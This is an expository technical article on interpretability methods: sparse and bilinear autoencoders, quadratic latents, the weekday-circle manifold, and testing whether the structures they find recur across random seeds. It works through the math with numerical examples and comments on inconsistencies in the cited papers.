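# Finding interpretable low-dimensional structure in neural activations and testing its stability across random seeds

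## Activations, subspaces and random seeds: the background

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network computes, based on examining its internals. Much of this work looks for structure in the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Examples include a line along which a concept grows stronger, a cluster that holds one kind of word, and a ring with the days of the week in order. Researchers often search for such structure by training a second model, an autoencoder, to compress and rebuild the activations. Training starts from random values, and a rerun from different ones can produce a different autoencoder. Anyone who reports a ring or a cluster therefore has to show that it comes from the network and not from one training run of the autoencoder. This problem is most severe for structure that spans several directions. Dooms, Wiggins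 and colleagues (2026) built a tool for finding such structure in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*.

### Activations, directions and subspaces

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers that every layer then revises. The list that one layer produces for one token is an *activation*, written x. It has d entries, where d depends on the architecture and is commonly between several hundred and several thousand. One can treat x as a point in a space with d axes, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. An image model produces the same kind of list for each patch of a picture.

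A *direction* is a vector w of length one in this space. The dot product wᵀx, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results, measures how far x extends along w. If a direction represents French text, activations from French text should have a large dot product with it and other activations a small one.

A *subspace* is the set of all weighted sums of some chosen directions. One direction gives a line through the origin, two independent directions give a plane, and r give an r-dimensional subspace. Many different sets of directions span the same subspace. For example, every point on a flat map can be written as a weighted sum of a north arrow and an east arrow, or of a north-east arrow and a north-west arrow.

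The *rank* of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its rows. If every row is a multiple of one row, the matrix has rank 1. An example is w wᵀ, where w is a vector with d entries. This is the d by d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the i-th and j-th entries of w. Adding a second matrix of this kind, made from a vector in a different direction, raises the rank to 2, and the rows then span a plane. Measured activations contain noise, so a matrix of them usually has full rank, and it is more useful to count the directions that account for most of the variation. Researchers usually start with principal component analysis (PCA), which orders directions by how much the data vary along each.

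### Concepts as directions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out the picture on which most later work builds. Each concept i has a direction wᵢ, a given token carries the concept to some degree zᵢ, and the activation is the sum

x = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + z₃w₃ + …

in which most of the zᵢ are zero for any one token. This is the *linear representation hypothesis*. The word "linear" covers only the step from the degrees zᵢ to the activation. Whether a sentence is sarcastic may depend on its words in a thoroughly nonlinear way, and the hypothesis allows for that. Elhage and colleagues gave an argument from efficiency: a network layer is mostly matrix multiplication, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in a single step, while a concept stored in some more tangled form would take several layers to read.

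A space with d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably handles far more concepts than that. But the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d, so a network that uses them can represent more concepts than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues call this *superposition*. It causes interference, in which the presence of one concept makes others look slightly present too.

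"Toy Models of Superposition" showed the effect in a small network that had to represent five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions forming a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart, so a concept present at strength 1 produces a reading of about 0.31 for each neighbour. This interference is tolerable because the concepts seldom occur together and a later nonlinear step can remove small readings.

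### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sparse sums of unknown directions, one can try to recover the directions from a large sample of activations. The *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is the standard tool for the job. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, it has one equation to encode an activation and one to decode it:

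z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The matrix W_enc has n rows, one for each learned unit, and d columns. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and most of the n values in z should be zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and the rebuilt activation x̂ is a weighted sum of the few columns whose values in z are not zero, plus a constant offset b_pre. Each learned unit is called a *latent*, its direction is its *atom*, and all the latents together form the *dictionary*. Many papers call a latent a "feature", which blurs the difference between what the autoencoder has learned and what the network uses. A dictionary typically has many more than d latents. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

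Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in z. The second term pushes latents towards zero, and λ sets how much error the training will accept in return for fewer active latents. It also shrinks the values that ought to be large. *TopK* sparsity avoids this. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced the method for image classification, and Gao and colleagues took it over for language models:

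z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then only the reconstruction error, with no penalty term.

An autoencoder can reach a low loss without learning meaningful atoms. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited latents and only one active at a time could reconstruct every activation perfectly by scattering atoms densely over the whole space, and its dictionary would have no structure.

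### Why the days of the week need a plane

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped the atoms of sparse autoencoders and found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the seven day names around a circle in calendar order. If the days are numbered from 0 (Monday) to 6 (Sunday), the idealised position of day a is the point (cos 2πa/7, sin 2πa/7) in a plane.

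A circle, which takes two dimensions, can place every day of the week next to both of its calendar neighbours, but a line cannot. Along the first coordinate alone, for example, Monday is at 1, and Tuesday and Sunday are both at 0.62. Tilting the direction slightly breaks the tie, but Tuesday and Sunday still come out side by side although they are two days apart.

Engels and colleagues call a concept *irreducible* if no rotation and shift of the axes splits it into parts that vary independently, or into parts that never occur at the same time. This distinguishes a two-dimensional concept from two directions that happen to appear together. Latitude and longitude might well count as two separate one-dimensional concepts under this definition, whereas the weekday circle scores well on softened versions of both conditions. The circle also affects the answers that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B give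 to questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Engels and colleagues overwrote the position on the circle in an early layer and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. This moved the answer almost as far as swapping in the entire activation from another question.

These results are consistent with the linear representation hypothesis in that the activation is still a sparse sum, but each term may come from a small subspace and not only from a line. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) write the term for a concept f as ρ·v, where ρ is the strength with which the concept is present and v is a unit vector that varies within a subspace V_f as the concept's value changes. The set of values v can take is the *manifold*. For the weekdays, the plane is the subspace and the circle is the manifold. The plane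 also contains points off the circle, where no weekday sits, and quite different shapes could lie in the same plane, so a method can find the right plane without revealing anything about the curve.

The flat circle is a simplification. Engels and colleagues note that the component with the most variation measures intensity, which makes the structure more like a cone. Modell and colleagues scaled every activation in Mistral 7B to the same length and found that the weekday loop bends through a third dimension that the two-dimensional picture leaves out.

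"Manifold" may also suggest more continuity than there is. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether the gaps between weekday activations carry meaning in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a clock time to the sentence rotated the activation by at most 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days, and pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. The paper concludes that the weekdays are seven discrete states arranged in a circle. This result concerns one concept whose values are already discrete, and colour or time may behave differently. Still, it is reason enough to use "manifold" only for the arrangement of the points and to leave open whether the gaps between them carry meaning.

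A sparse autoencoder cannot represent a circle with one atom, because each atom is a single direction. Two atoms at right angles could span the plane, but both would have to be active for most points, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Engels and colleagues expect the autoencoder to learn many atoms instead, each covering part of the circle. If the points filled the circle evenly, rotating all of these atoms by a few degrees would not worsen error or sparsity. In practice, the random initialization would then determine which part of the circle each atom covers.

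### What a random seed fixes

A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. The same seed gives the same sequence of "random" numbers, so a researcher can repeat a run by reusing the seed or vary it by changing the seed. When someone trains an autoencoder, the seed sets the initial weights and, in some set-ups, the order of the training data. Two studies varied only the initial weights and kept the data and their order the same: *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026). Both found that many latents change from run to run. Paulo and Belrose's explanation is that the loss has many local optima and the initial weights influence which one the training reaches.

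These experiments vary the *analysis seed*, which is the autoencoder's seed, and leave the network under study unchanged. That network's own training also depended on a random seed, the *network seed*. Varying the network seed takes far more compute, because each new value requires training a language model again. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) did this for small models, with nine new runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed in that work fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. The training code shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, so runs with different seeds train on different sequences even when they use the same corpus.

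Varying the analysis seed tests whether a structure belongs to the network or to one fit of the autoencoder. Varying the network seed tests whether the structure follows from the architecture and training data or is peculiar to one trained network. If every autoencoder finds a ring in one network and none finds it in a network trained with a different seed, the ring may be real but specific to the first network.

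Two autoencoders trained on one network work in the same d axes, so their atoms are directly comparable. Comparing two networks is harder because they don't share axes. Elhage and colleagues observe that applying any invertible matrix to a word embedding, then undoing it in the weights that follow, gives an identical model with entirely different coordinates. A direction in one network therefore has no obvious counterpart in another until someone aligns the two spaces.

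Paulo and Belrose recall the ambition to list every feature in a model and then verify, for instance, that the model will never lie. Seed dependence matters for this goal because a list that changes with the autoencoder's starting weights cannot serve as an inventory of the network. A structure that disappears when the analysis is rerun on the same network and data does not come from the network alone.

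Inspecting latents cannot replace testing whether they recur across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic explanations of the latents could still score highly, although the share of latents that recurred across seeds fell sharply. A shared seed can also make agreement between autoencoders look stronger than it is. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in its Gemma Scope collection used the same seed, and they suspect that an earlier success in matching latents between neighbouring layers depended on this.

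### Three levels of recurrence

Whether two runs have found the same structure depends on what we compare. If one run places two atoms in the weekday plane at 0° and 90°, and another places them at 45° and 135°, the individual atoms differ but span the same plane.

The two runs match completely at the level of the *subspace*, because both pairs of atoms span the same plane, but not at the level of the *latent*, because every atom in one run is at least 45° from every atom in the other. Gerasimov and colleagues report this pattern for sparse autoencoders across seeds, and Dooms and colleagues report it for bilinear autoencoders that differ in their sparsity penalty. Agreement between subspaces is informative only if the subspaces are small. A dictionary with many more atoms than d normally spans all of activation space, so two such dictionaries have the same span even if they have little else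 in common.

The *shape* is the pattern the activations form when projected into the subspace, such as a ring, a cone or seven clumps. If the network, the activations and the plane are exactly the same, the shape must be the same too, so seeing it twice adds no evidence. Whether the shape recurs becomes a separate question when the two planes match only roughly, or when each run's plot includes only the activations on which that run's latents fire. When the network seed changes, the shape may be the easiest of the three to compare, because the distances among seven points can be compared without first matching the two networks' axes.

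## How a bilinear autoencoder encodes, reconstructs and is trained

A latent in a sparse autoencoder responds to a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so it can only pick out a direction. A latent in a bilinear autoencoder responds to a weighted sum of *products* of two entries, such as x₁², x₁x₂ or x₃x₇. It can therefore express properties that no weighted sum of entries can, such as a point's distance from the origin, which follows from x₁² + x₂². The bilinear autoencoder also has much more to reconstruct, because an activation with 1,024 entries has more than half a million distinct pairwise products. Much of its design consists of ways to train on those products without computing them all explicitly.

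### From a gated unit to a quadratic latent

The encoder is borrowed from language models themselves. A transformer, the architecture behind most of them, alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token's activation separately. Many recent models build the MLP from a *gated linear unit* (GLU):

GLU(x) = C(σ(Lx) ⊙ Rx)

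L and R are matrices with h rows and d columns, C has k rows and h columns, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each of the h hidden units takes the dot products of x with a row of L and a row of R, and multiplies them. The function σ is a nonlinear gate. Swish, a common choice, leaves large positive values almost unchanged and maps large negative ones close to zero, so the first dot product controls how much of the second gets through.

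Leaving out σ gives a *bilinear layer*. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) measured how this affects a language model's loss. Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer transformers with about 30 million parameters on short, simple stories. The bilinear version ended at a loss of 1.337, against 1.321 with a Swish gate (lower is better), and the gated model needed 6% fewer passes over the data to match the bilinear one. When both had the same training time, the gap shrank to 0.001. They also took TinyLlama, an already trained model with 1.1 billion parameters, and gradually removed its gates over 120 million tokens of further training. After another 280 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept its gates.

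These results concern layers inside a language model, which serve a different purpose from an autoencoder. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025), which describes an earlier version of the method, offers more direct evidence. Putting a gate back into the encoder worsened reconstruction and raised the total loss. Applying TopK after the multiplication gave competitive reconstructions only with more than 500 latents active at once. The paper lists both findings under "Anecdata", and it seems right to treat them as anecdotal.

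Without the gate, the algebra is simple. Hidden unit j multiplies lⱼᵀx by rⱼᵀx, where lⱼ and rⱼ are the j-th rows of L and R, and this product equals xᵀ(lⱼrⱼᵀ)x. Latent i is a weighted sum of hidden units, with the weights in row i of C:

zᵢ = Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ (lⱼᵀx)(rⱼᵀx) = xᵀWᵢx, where Wᵢ = Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ lⱼrⱼᵀ

Written out in full, xᵀWᵢx multiplies each entry of Wᵢ by the product of two entries of x and adds the results. Those products are the entries of X = xxᵀ, so

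zᵢ = ⟨Wᵢ, X⟩

where the angle brackets stand for a dot product taken over all the entries of two matrices. The latent is quadratic in x but linear in X. The space of d by d matrices that contains X is the *lifted space*, and working there turns a quadratic autoencoder into a linear one.

One benefit is that the sum of two latents is another quadratic latent. For every x, z₁ + z₂ = xᵀ(W₁ + W₂)x, so one can compute the new latent's matrix from the weights alone. The mixing matrix C combines latents in this way into composite latents, which cover a small subspace.

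Only the symmetric part of Wᵢ affects the latent's value. Because x₁x₂ = x₂x₁, moving weight from one product to the other doesn't change the latent, so ½(Wᵢ + Wᵢᵀ) can replace Wᵢ. Symmetric matrices are also easier to analyse, because their eigenvalues are real and their eigenvectors can be chosen to be orthogonal.

### Reconstructing the products

Unrolling each Wᵢ into a row of d² numbers and stacking the k rows gives one large matrix W. With X unrolled in the same way, the encoder is z = WX. The decoder applies the same weights in reverse:

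X̂ = Wᵀz = WᵀWX

The reconstruction is X̂ = z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + … + z_kW_k. This has the same form as the reconstruction in a sparse autoencoder, with matrices in place of directions, but the target is the whole table of products. The estimate X̂ is generally not the table of products of any single vector.

A sparse autoencoder applies ReLU or TopK between the encoder and the decoder, so their weights play different roles. A bilinear autoencoder has no nonlinearity between the two in the lifted space. The linear map from X to X̂ through k numbers that minimizes squared error is an orthogonal projection onto a k-dimensional subspace, much as in PCA. Every orthogonal projection has the form WᵀW, where the rows of W are perpendicular unit vectors. So if the Wᵢ can be any matrices, using the encoder's transpose as the decoder does not, in principle, raise the lowest achievable reconstruction error.

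In practice L, R and C restrict the Wᵢ, so the question is partly empirical. Dooms and Gauderis report that separate decoder weights made a negligible difference, and Dooms and colleagues found that tying the weights did not affect reconstruction. Tying also makes each latent easier to interpret, because it adds the same pattern to the reconstruction that it detects in the input.

In the tied form, the reconstruction depends on the weights only through the product WᵀW. For any k by k rotation Q, (QW)ᵀ(QW) = WᵀQᵀQW = WᵀW, so rotating the latents into one another can change every latent without changing the reconstruction. Two runs with different seeds could therefore produce the same X̂ and share no latents. Only the restrictions on the form of each Wᵢ and the penalties described below favour one set of latents over another.

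The bilinear autoencoder also cannot copy its input. A sparse autoencoder with more latents than the activation has entries could do so if nothing enforced sparsity. The 2026 bilinear autoencoder has 8,192 latents, eight times the 1,024 entries of x but only 1.6% of the 524,800 distinct products of those entries, so it has to discard most of the lifted space even without a sparsity penalty.

### The kernel trick

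The reconstruction error is the squared difference between X̂ and X, summed over all d² entries. With d = 1,024 that means 1,048,576 entries for every token, and W would hold about 8.6 billion numbers. The *kernel trick* gives the exact error without forming X, X̂ or W. It starts by expanding the square:

‖X̂ − X‖² = ‖X̂‖² − 2⟨X̂, X⟩ + ‖X‖²

Since X̂ is the sum of the matrices zᵢWᵢ, its squared size ‖X̂‖² is the sum of zᵢzⱼ⟨Wᵢ, Wⱼ⟩ over all pairs of latents. Collecting the numbers ⟨Wᵢ, Wⱼ⟩ in a k by k matrix K = WWᵀ turns this into zᵀKz. The middle term is simpler still. ⟨X̂, X⟩ is the sum of zᵢ⟨Wᵢ, X⟩, and ⟨Wᵢ, X⟩ is zᵢ itself, so the result is ‖z‖². This step relies on the decoder being the encoder's transpose. Finally, ‖X‖² equals ‖x‖⁴. Altogether,

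error = zᵀKz − 2‖z‖² + ‖X‖²

K is cheap to compute as well. When each latent consists of one hidden unit, Wᵢ = lᵢrᵢᵀ, and the overlap of two latents is a product of two ordinary dot products: ⟨lᵢrᵢᵀ, lⱼrⱼᵀ⟩ = (lᵢᵀlⱼ)(rᵢᵀrⱼ). For all pairs at once, K = LLᵀ ⊙ RRᵀ. With the mixing matrix included, this becomes

K = C(LLᵀ ⊙ RRᵀ)Cᵀ

for a C with k rows and h columns. Dooms and colleagues print the two transposes the other way round, which does not fit the shape they give for C. Their pseudocode also uses ‖x‖² for the last term of the error, and that is correct only for activations of length one.

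This K describes the matrices Wᵢ as L, R and C produce them, before any symmetrizing. If lⱼ and rⱼ differ, X̂ can have an antisymmetric part. Because X is symmetric, that part is entirely error, and the training loss penalizes it.

A two-entry activation is enough to check the formula. Let x = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, and let two latents have the atoms e₁e₁ᵀ and e₂e₂ᵀ, where e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1). Then z = (0.6², 0.8²) = (0.36, 0.64). The atoms do not overlap, so K is the identity matrix and zᵀKz = ‖z‖² = 0.1296 + 0.4096 = 0.5392. The error is

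0.5392 − 2 × 0.5392 + 1 = 0.4608

Calculating the error directly gives the same result. X has 0.36 and 0.64 on its diagonal and 0.48 in both off-diagonal positions, while X̂ has the same diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The squared differences add up to 2 × 0.48² = 0.4608. These two latents capture the size of each entry of x but miss the product x₁x₂. A third latent with 1/√2 in both off-diagonal positions would take the value 0.679 and reduce the error to zero.

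The off-diagonal entries of K matter once atoms overlap. Suppose the third atom is instead wwᵀ with w = (e₁ + e₂)/√2. The new latent takes the value 0.98, and its atom has an overlap of 0.5 with each of the others. Now zᵀKz is 2.4796 and ‖z‖² is 1.4996, which gives an error of 0.4804, slightly more than with two latents. The new atom supplies the missing product almost exactly, 0.49 instead of 0.48, but it also adds 0.49 to each diagonal entry, and those were already right. During training, the term zᵀKz penalizes this double counting.

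L and R together hold 34 million numbers, compared with 8.6 billion for W. K depends only on the weights, so it can be computed once for a whole batch of tokens. Computing zᵀKz then takes about k² multiplications per token, or 67 million with 8,192 latents. That is eight times as many as multiplying the activation by one matrix with 8,192 rows and 1,024 columns. Doubling the number of latents quadruples the multiplications per token.

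Storing all of K would also require memory for 67 million numbers, but a program can compute K in blocks, add each block's contribution to zᵀKz and then discard the block. Because K is symmetric, the program needs to compute only half the blocks. According to Dooms and Gauderis, the time this method takes grows with the square of the number of latents, while the memory it uses grows only linearly.

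### Sparsity without shrinkage

Low reconstruction error alone does not make the latents interpretable, as the rotation argument shows. The encoder also has no ReLU or TopK step to set most latents to zero, so the loss must include a term that favours latents that respond to few tokens. The usual penalty on absolute values does this, but it also shrinks every latent.

Dooms and Gauderis use the *Hoyer density* instead, based on a measure of sparseness that Patrik Hoyer introduced for matrix factorization. Let u be the list of values that one latent takes on the n tokens of a batch. Its density is

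(‖u‖₁ / ‖u‖₂ − 1) / (√n − 1)

where ‖u‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖u‖₂ is the ordinary length of u. A latent that is nonzero on a single token scores 0, and one with the same absolute value on every token scores 1. Values drawn from a normal distribution around zero score about 0.8. With four tokens, the values (2, 1, 0, 0) score 0.34, and so do (0.02, 0.01, 0, 0).

Dividing a latent by 100 leaves its density unchanged, so shrinking it does not lower the penalty. This also helps against *dead latents*, which no longer fire on anything and have stopped learning. A penalty on absolute values is lowest when a latent is zero everywhere, whereas density depends only on how the latent's activity is spread over the tokens. The encoder probably helps too. A ReLU is flat for negative inputs, so a latent whose input is negative on every token gets no gradient, but a product of two dot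 products has no such flat region. In *Bilinear Autoencoders*, a short summary of the 2025 work, Dooms and Gauderis claim that the penalty avoids dead latents altogether. The argument is plausible, but they don't report how many latents die with and without the penalty.

The density is computed for each latent across tokens, so penalizing it makes each latent selective. Unlike TopK, the penalty doesn't fix how many latents are active at once. On layer 18 of the language model Qwen3-0.6B, raising the penalty's weight from 0 to 0.1 lowered the average density from 0.6 to 0.2 without worsening reconstruction. The latents still have no sharp cutoff, but they can be very selective. Dooms and Gauderis sampled 128,000 values of a latent that responds to possessive pronouns and found that 99% were below 0.00002. Their text and figure caption are inconsistent about whether this autoencoder had the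 penalty, so the example is weak evidence of the penalty's effect.

The 2026 version subtracts a learned offset bᵢ from a latent's values before it measures their density. A latent with the values (5, 5, 5, 9) has a density of 0.92, although only one token is unusual. Subtracting an offset of 5 gives (0, 0, 0, 4), which has a density of 0. A latent can then count as sparse whatever its usual value is, as long as it differs from that value on few tokens. The points where xᵀWᵢx equals bᵢ form a surface in activation space, and Dooms and colleagues argue that the penalty therefore favors latents whose surfaces line up with structure in the data.

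The offset appears only in the penalty, and the reconstruction uses zᵢ itself. A latent at its resting value bᵢ therefore adds bᵢWᵢ to the reconstruction, whereas inactive latents in the usual sparse sum contribute nothing.

The full loss is the error plus α times the average density of the latents, where α sets the penalty's strength. Dooms and colleagues divide each token's error by ‖X‖². Without the division, an activation twice as long as another would count sixteen times as much, since ‖X‖² = ‖x‖⁴. The 2025 version instead scales every activation to length one, which has the same effect.

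### Ordering the latents by importance

PCA orders its directions by how much variation they capture, so the first ten capture at least as much as any other ten. Autoencoder latents normally have no such order. Earlier methods imposed one by choosing cut-off points at random during training or by retraining on the remaining error. Dooms and Gauderis add an ordering loss that covers all cut-off points at once. The loss sums the errors from reconstructing X with the first latent alone, the first two, the first three and so on, using weights w₁, w₂, …, w_k.

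The kernel trick still applies, so this does not take k times the work. Latents i and j contribute together only to reconstructions that keep at least the first max(i, j) latents. In the first term of the error, Kᵢⱼ is therefore multiplied by the sum of the weights from position max(i, j) onwards. For example, with three latents and equal weights of 1/3, the diagonal entries K₁₁, K₂₂ and K₃₃ are multiplied by 1, 2/3 and 1/3. The middle term changes in the same way, so the calculation needs only one extra entry-by-entry multiplication of K.

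In the example with x = (0.6, 0.8) and two atoms, putting e₂e₂ᵀ first gives an error of 0.5904 with one latent and 0.4608 with both, an average of 0.5256. The opposite order gives 0.8704 and then 0.4608, an average of 0.6656. The loss is lower when the atom with the larger contribution comes first.

In the experiments, ordered autoencoders reached a low error with far fewer latents, but the full set offered a worse trade-off between error and density than an unordered dictionary. Latents that fire on many tokens moved to the front of the ordering. Dooms and Gauderis noticed that late in training, as the learning rate fell, the reconstruction error rose while the total loss went down. They took this as a sign that latents were still changing places in the ordering. In principle, an ordering should reduce the freedom to rotate latents into one another, because a rotation that mixes early and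 late latents generally changes the errors at the intermediate cut-off points. The 2026 recipe does not include an ordering.

### The training recipe

Both versions train quickly on one consumer graphics card, an RTX 4080. The table compares the basic 2025 autoencoder, in which every latent is a single hidden unit, with the 2026 default settings.

| Setting | Dooms and Gauderis | Dooms and colleagues |
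|---|---|---|
| Network studied | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3.5-0.8B |
| Entries per activation (d) | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Latents (k) | 16,384 | 8,192 |
| Hidden units (h) | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Tokens per batch | 64 × 256 | 32 × 256 |
| Training steps | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Learning rate | 0.01, falling to 0 in the second half | 0.03 throughout |
| Penalty weight (α) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Training time | about 10 minutes | about 15 minutes |

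Both papers list about 8 million training tokens, but in each case the batch size times the number of steps is 16.8 million. The 2025 paper also gives 16 million in its text. The 2026 paper describes a run on about 64 million tokens as eight times longer than the standard one, which again implies 8 million.

L and R start as random matrices with perpendicular columns (*orthogonal initialization*). Dooms and colleagues found that this makes reconstruction very slightly worse but leads to sparser solutions than Xavier initialization, which draws every weight independently. The optimizer is Muon, which orthogonalizes each update to a weight matrix. Dooms and Gauderis report that it converged two to ten times faster than the standard optimizer, Adam, and the 2026 paper reports a speedup of up to five times. The penalty weight rises from zero over the first 256 steps, so that the autoencoder learns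 to reconstruct before the penalty pushes it toward sparsity.

For composite latents, training must also make the mixing matrix C sparse. During the first half of the run, it gradually sets the smallest entries to zero until 0.1% remain, which leaves an average of about 16 hidden units per latent. The set of entries that can be nonzero is fixed for the last 20% of the run.

Two details of the training recipe matter when comparing seeds. Neither version shuffles its data, so changing the analysis seed presumably changes the starting weights but not the order of the text. The runs are also short. When Dooms and Gauderis trained a larger autoencoder on 256 million tokens, its training metrics improved steadily throughout, so a standard run has probably not converged. Some of the difference between two standard runs might therefore disappear with longer training.

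### Activations that differ only in sign

Replacing x with −x leaves every product of two entries unchanged, since (−x)(−x)ᵀ = xxᵀ. For example, the activations (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8) have the same X, so they produce the same latents and the same reconstruction, whatever the weights. Even a perfect X̂ therefore determines x only up to its sign. Researchers often test a sparse autoencoder by putting the reconstructed activation back into the network and measuring how much worse the network's predictions become. This test is harder to apply to a bilinear autoencoder, which outputs X̂ rather than an activation.

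Dooms and colleagues present the symmetry as an advantage when a network stores one concept along both directions of a line, because a sparse autoencoder would need two latents for that concept. They refer to the opposite pairs of directions in "Toy Models of Superposition", but the two directions in those pairs represented *different* concepts. A latent of the form (wᵀx)² would respond equally to both directions and merge two concepts that the network keeps separate.

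The design loses only the sign of the whole vector. It keeps the relative signs of the entries, because x₁x₂ is positive when the two entries have the same sign and negative when they differ. How much this loss matters for a real network depends on where its activations lie. If all activations share a large common component, two opposite concepts might appear as (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). These points are not negatives of each other, and the product x₁x₂ separates them.

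One could also supply the common component artificially. Pearce and colleagues append a constant 1 to the input of a bilinear layer, which turns the product of two dot products into

(lᵀx + b)(rᵀx + c) = (lᵀx)(rᵀx) + c lᵀx + b rᵀx + bc

The two middle terms are linear in x and change sign when x does. Neither recipe for the autoencoder includes such constants, and Dooms and Gauderis mention bias terms only as future work, for restricting latents to known shapes. Adding them might not be enough. Pearce and colleagues found that bias terms helped on some toy tasks, but that training often led to purely quadratic solutions that made little use of them.

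## How quadratic latents combine to describe a manifold

The mixing matrix C affects what a bilinear latent can respond to. A latent that uses one hidden unit can measure little more than how far an activation extends along a line, while a latent that combines several can cover the plane that holds the ring of weekdays. Dooms and colleagues define three settings of C and pair each with a hypothesis about how networks arrange concepts.

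### Three hypotheses about the dictionary

The broadest is the *quadratic representation hypothesis*. An activation x satisfies it if there are symmetric matrices W₁, …, W_k and a sparse list of values z such that

xxᵀ = z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + … + z_kW_k

This carries the linear representation hypothesis over to the lifted space. The *atomic* hypothesis adds that every matrix has rank 1, so Wᵢ = wᵢwᵢᵀ. The *composite* hypothesis lies between the two. All latents share a set of base directions w₁, …, w_h, and each matrix is a weighted sum of a few of them:

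Wᵢ = Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ wⱼwⱼᵀ, with most Cᵢⱼ equal to zero

The hypotheses are nested, because an atomic latent is a composite with one term and every composite is a symmetric matrix.

| Hypothesis | Form of Wᵢ | Mixing matrix C | Surfaces on which the latent is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | wᵢwᵢᵀ | identity | pairs of parallel hyperplanes |
| Composite | weighted sum of a few wⱼwⱼᵀ | 0.1% of entries nonzero | ellipsoids or hyperboloids within a small subspace |
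| Quadratic | any symmetric matrix | unrestricted | any quadric (surface with a quadratic equation) centred on the origin |

A composite dictionary is sparse in two ways. The values z change with every token, and few should be large at once. The grouping in C is also sparse, but it stays the same for all tokens once training ends. The 0.1% limit applies to C as a whole, so training can give one latent dozens of hidden units and another only one. With the default sizes, each hidden unit feeds about eight latents on average.

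The quadratic setting is more constrained in practice than its definition. Storing 8,192 arbitrary matrices is impractical, so Dooms and colleagues build every Wᵢ from the same 16,384 hidden units and remove only the limit on C, though a single latent can still reach full rank.

Dooms and colleagues treat the hypotheses as working assumptions, which any dictionary method needs, and use reconstruction error to measure how well each one fits. The atomic version is strict. Suppose x = w₁ + w₂, the sum of two perpendicular concept directions. Then xxᵀ contains the cross term w₁w₂ᵀ + w₂w₁ᵀ, which no weighting of w₁w₁ᵀ and w₂w₂ᵀ can supply, so the dictionary needs another atom for the combination. In general, an activation made of m concepts has m squares and m(m − 1)/2 cross terms, so 32 active concepts produce 528 terms in the lifted space. A linearly sparse activation can therefore be far from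 sparse in that space.

### Where a latent fires

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) calls the set of activations on which a latent fires its *receptive field*. The form of the encoder determines which receptive fields are possible, so choosing an autoencoder means making an assumption about how concepts are arranged. A latent with a ReLU fires on a *half-space*, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. With TopK, a latent's value must also be among the k largest, and the Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* describes the resulting assumption as that concepts are separated by angle.

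Adding two directions of a sparse autoencoder only gives another direction, since w₁ᵀx + w₂ᵀx = (w₁ + w₂)ᵀx. The half-space defined by the new direction is rotated, but its boundary is still flat. Dooms and colleagues give this as the main reason to use quadratic latents instead.

The argument applies to the latents' directions, not to their outputs after the ReLU. For example, the outputs of four latents pointing along x₁, −x₁, x₂ and −x₂ add up to |x₁| + |x₂|, which is constant on a square around the origin. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) makes the general point that one ReLU latent marks a half-space, while several together mark a region bounded by hyperplanes. A group of ordinary latents can therefore enclose a ring, but the sparse autoencoder has no single unit that represents the group and no weight that records which latents belong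 to it.

An atomic latent fires where (wᵀx)² exceeds some threshold τ, so wᵀx must be above √τ or below −√τ. Dooms and colleagues call this receptive field a "symmetric slab", although the latent does not fire in the slab between the hyperplanes wᵀx = ±√τ. The analyst chooses the threshold, because the encoder has no cutoff.

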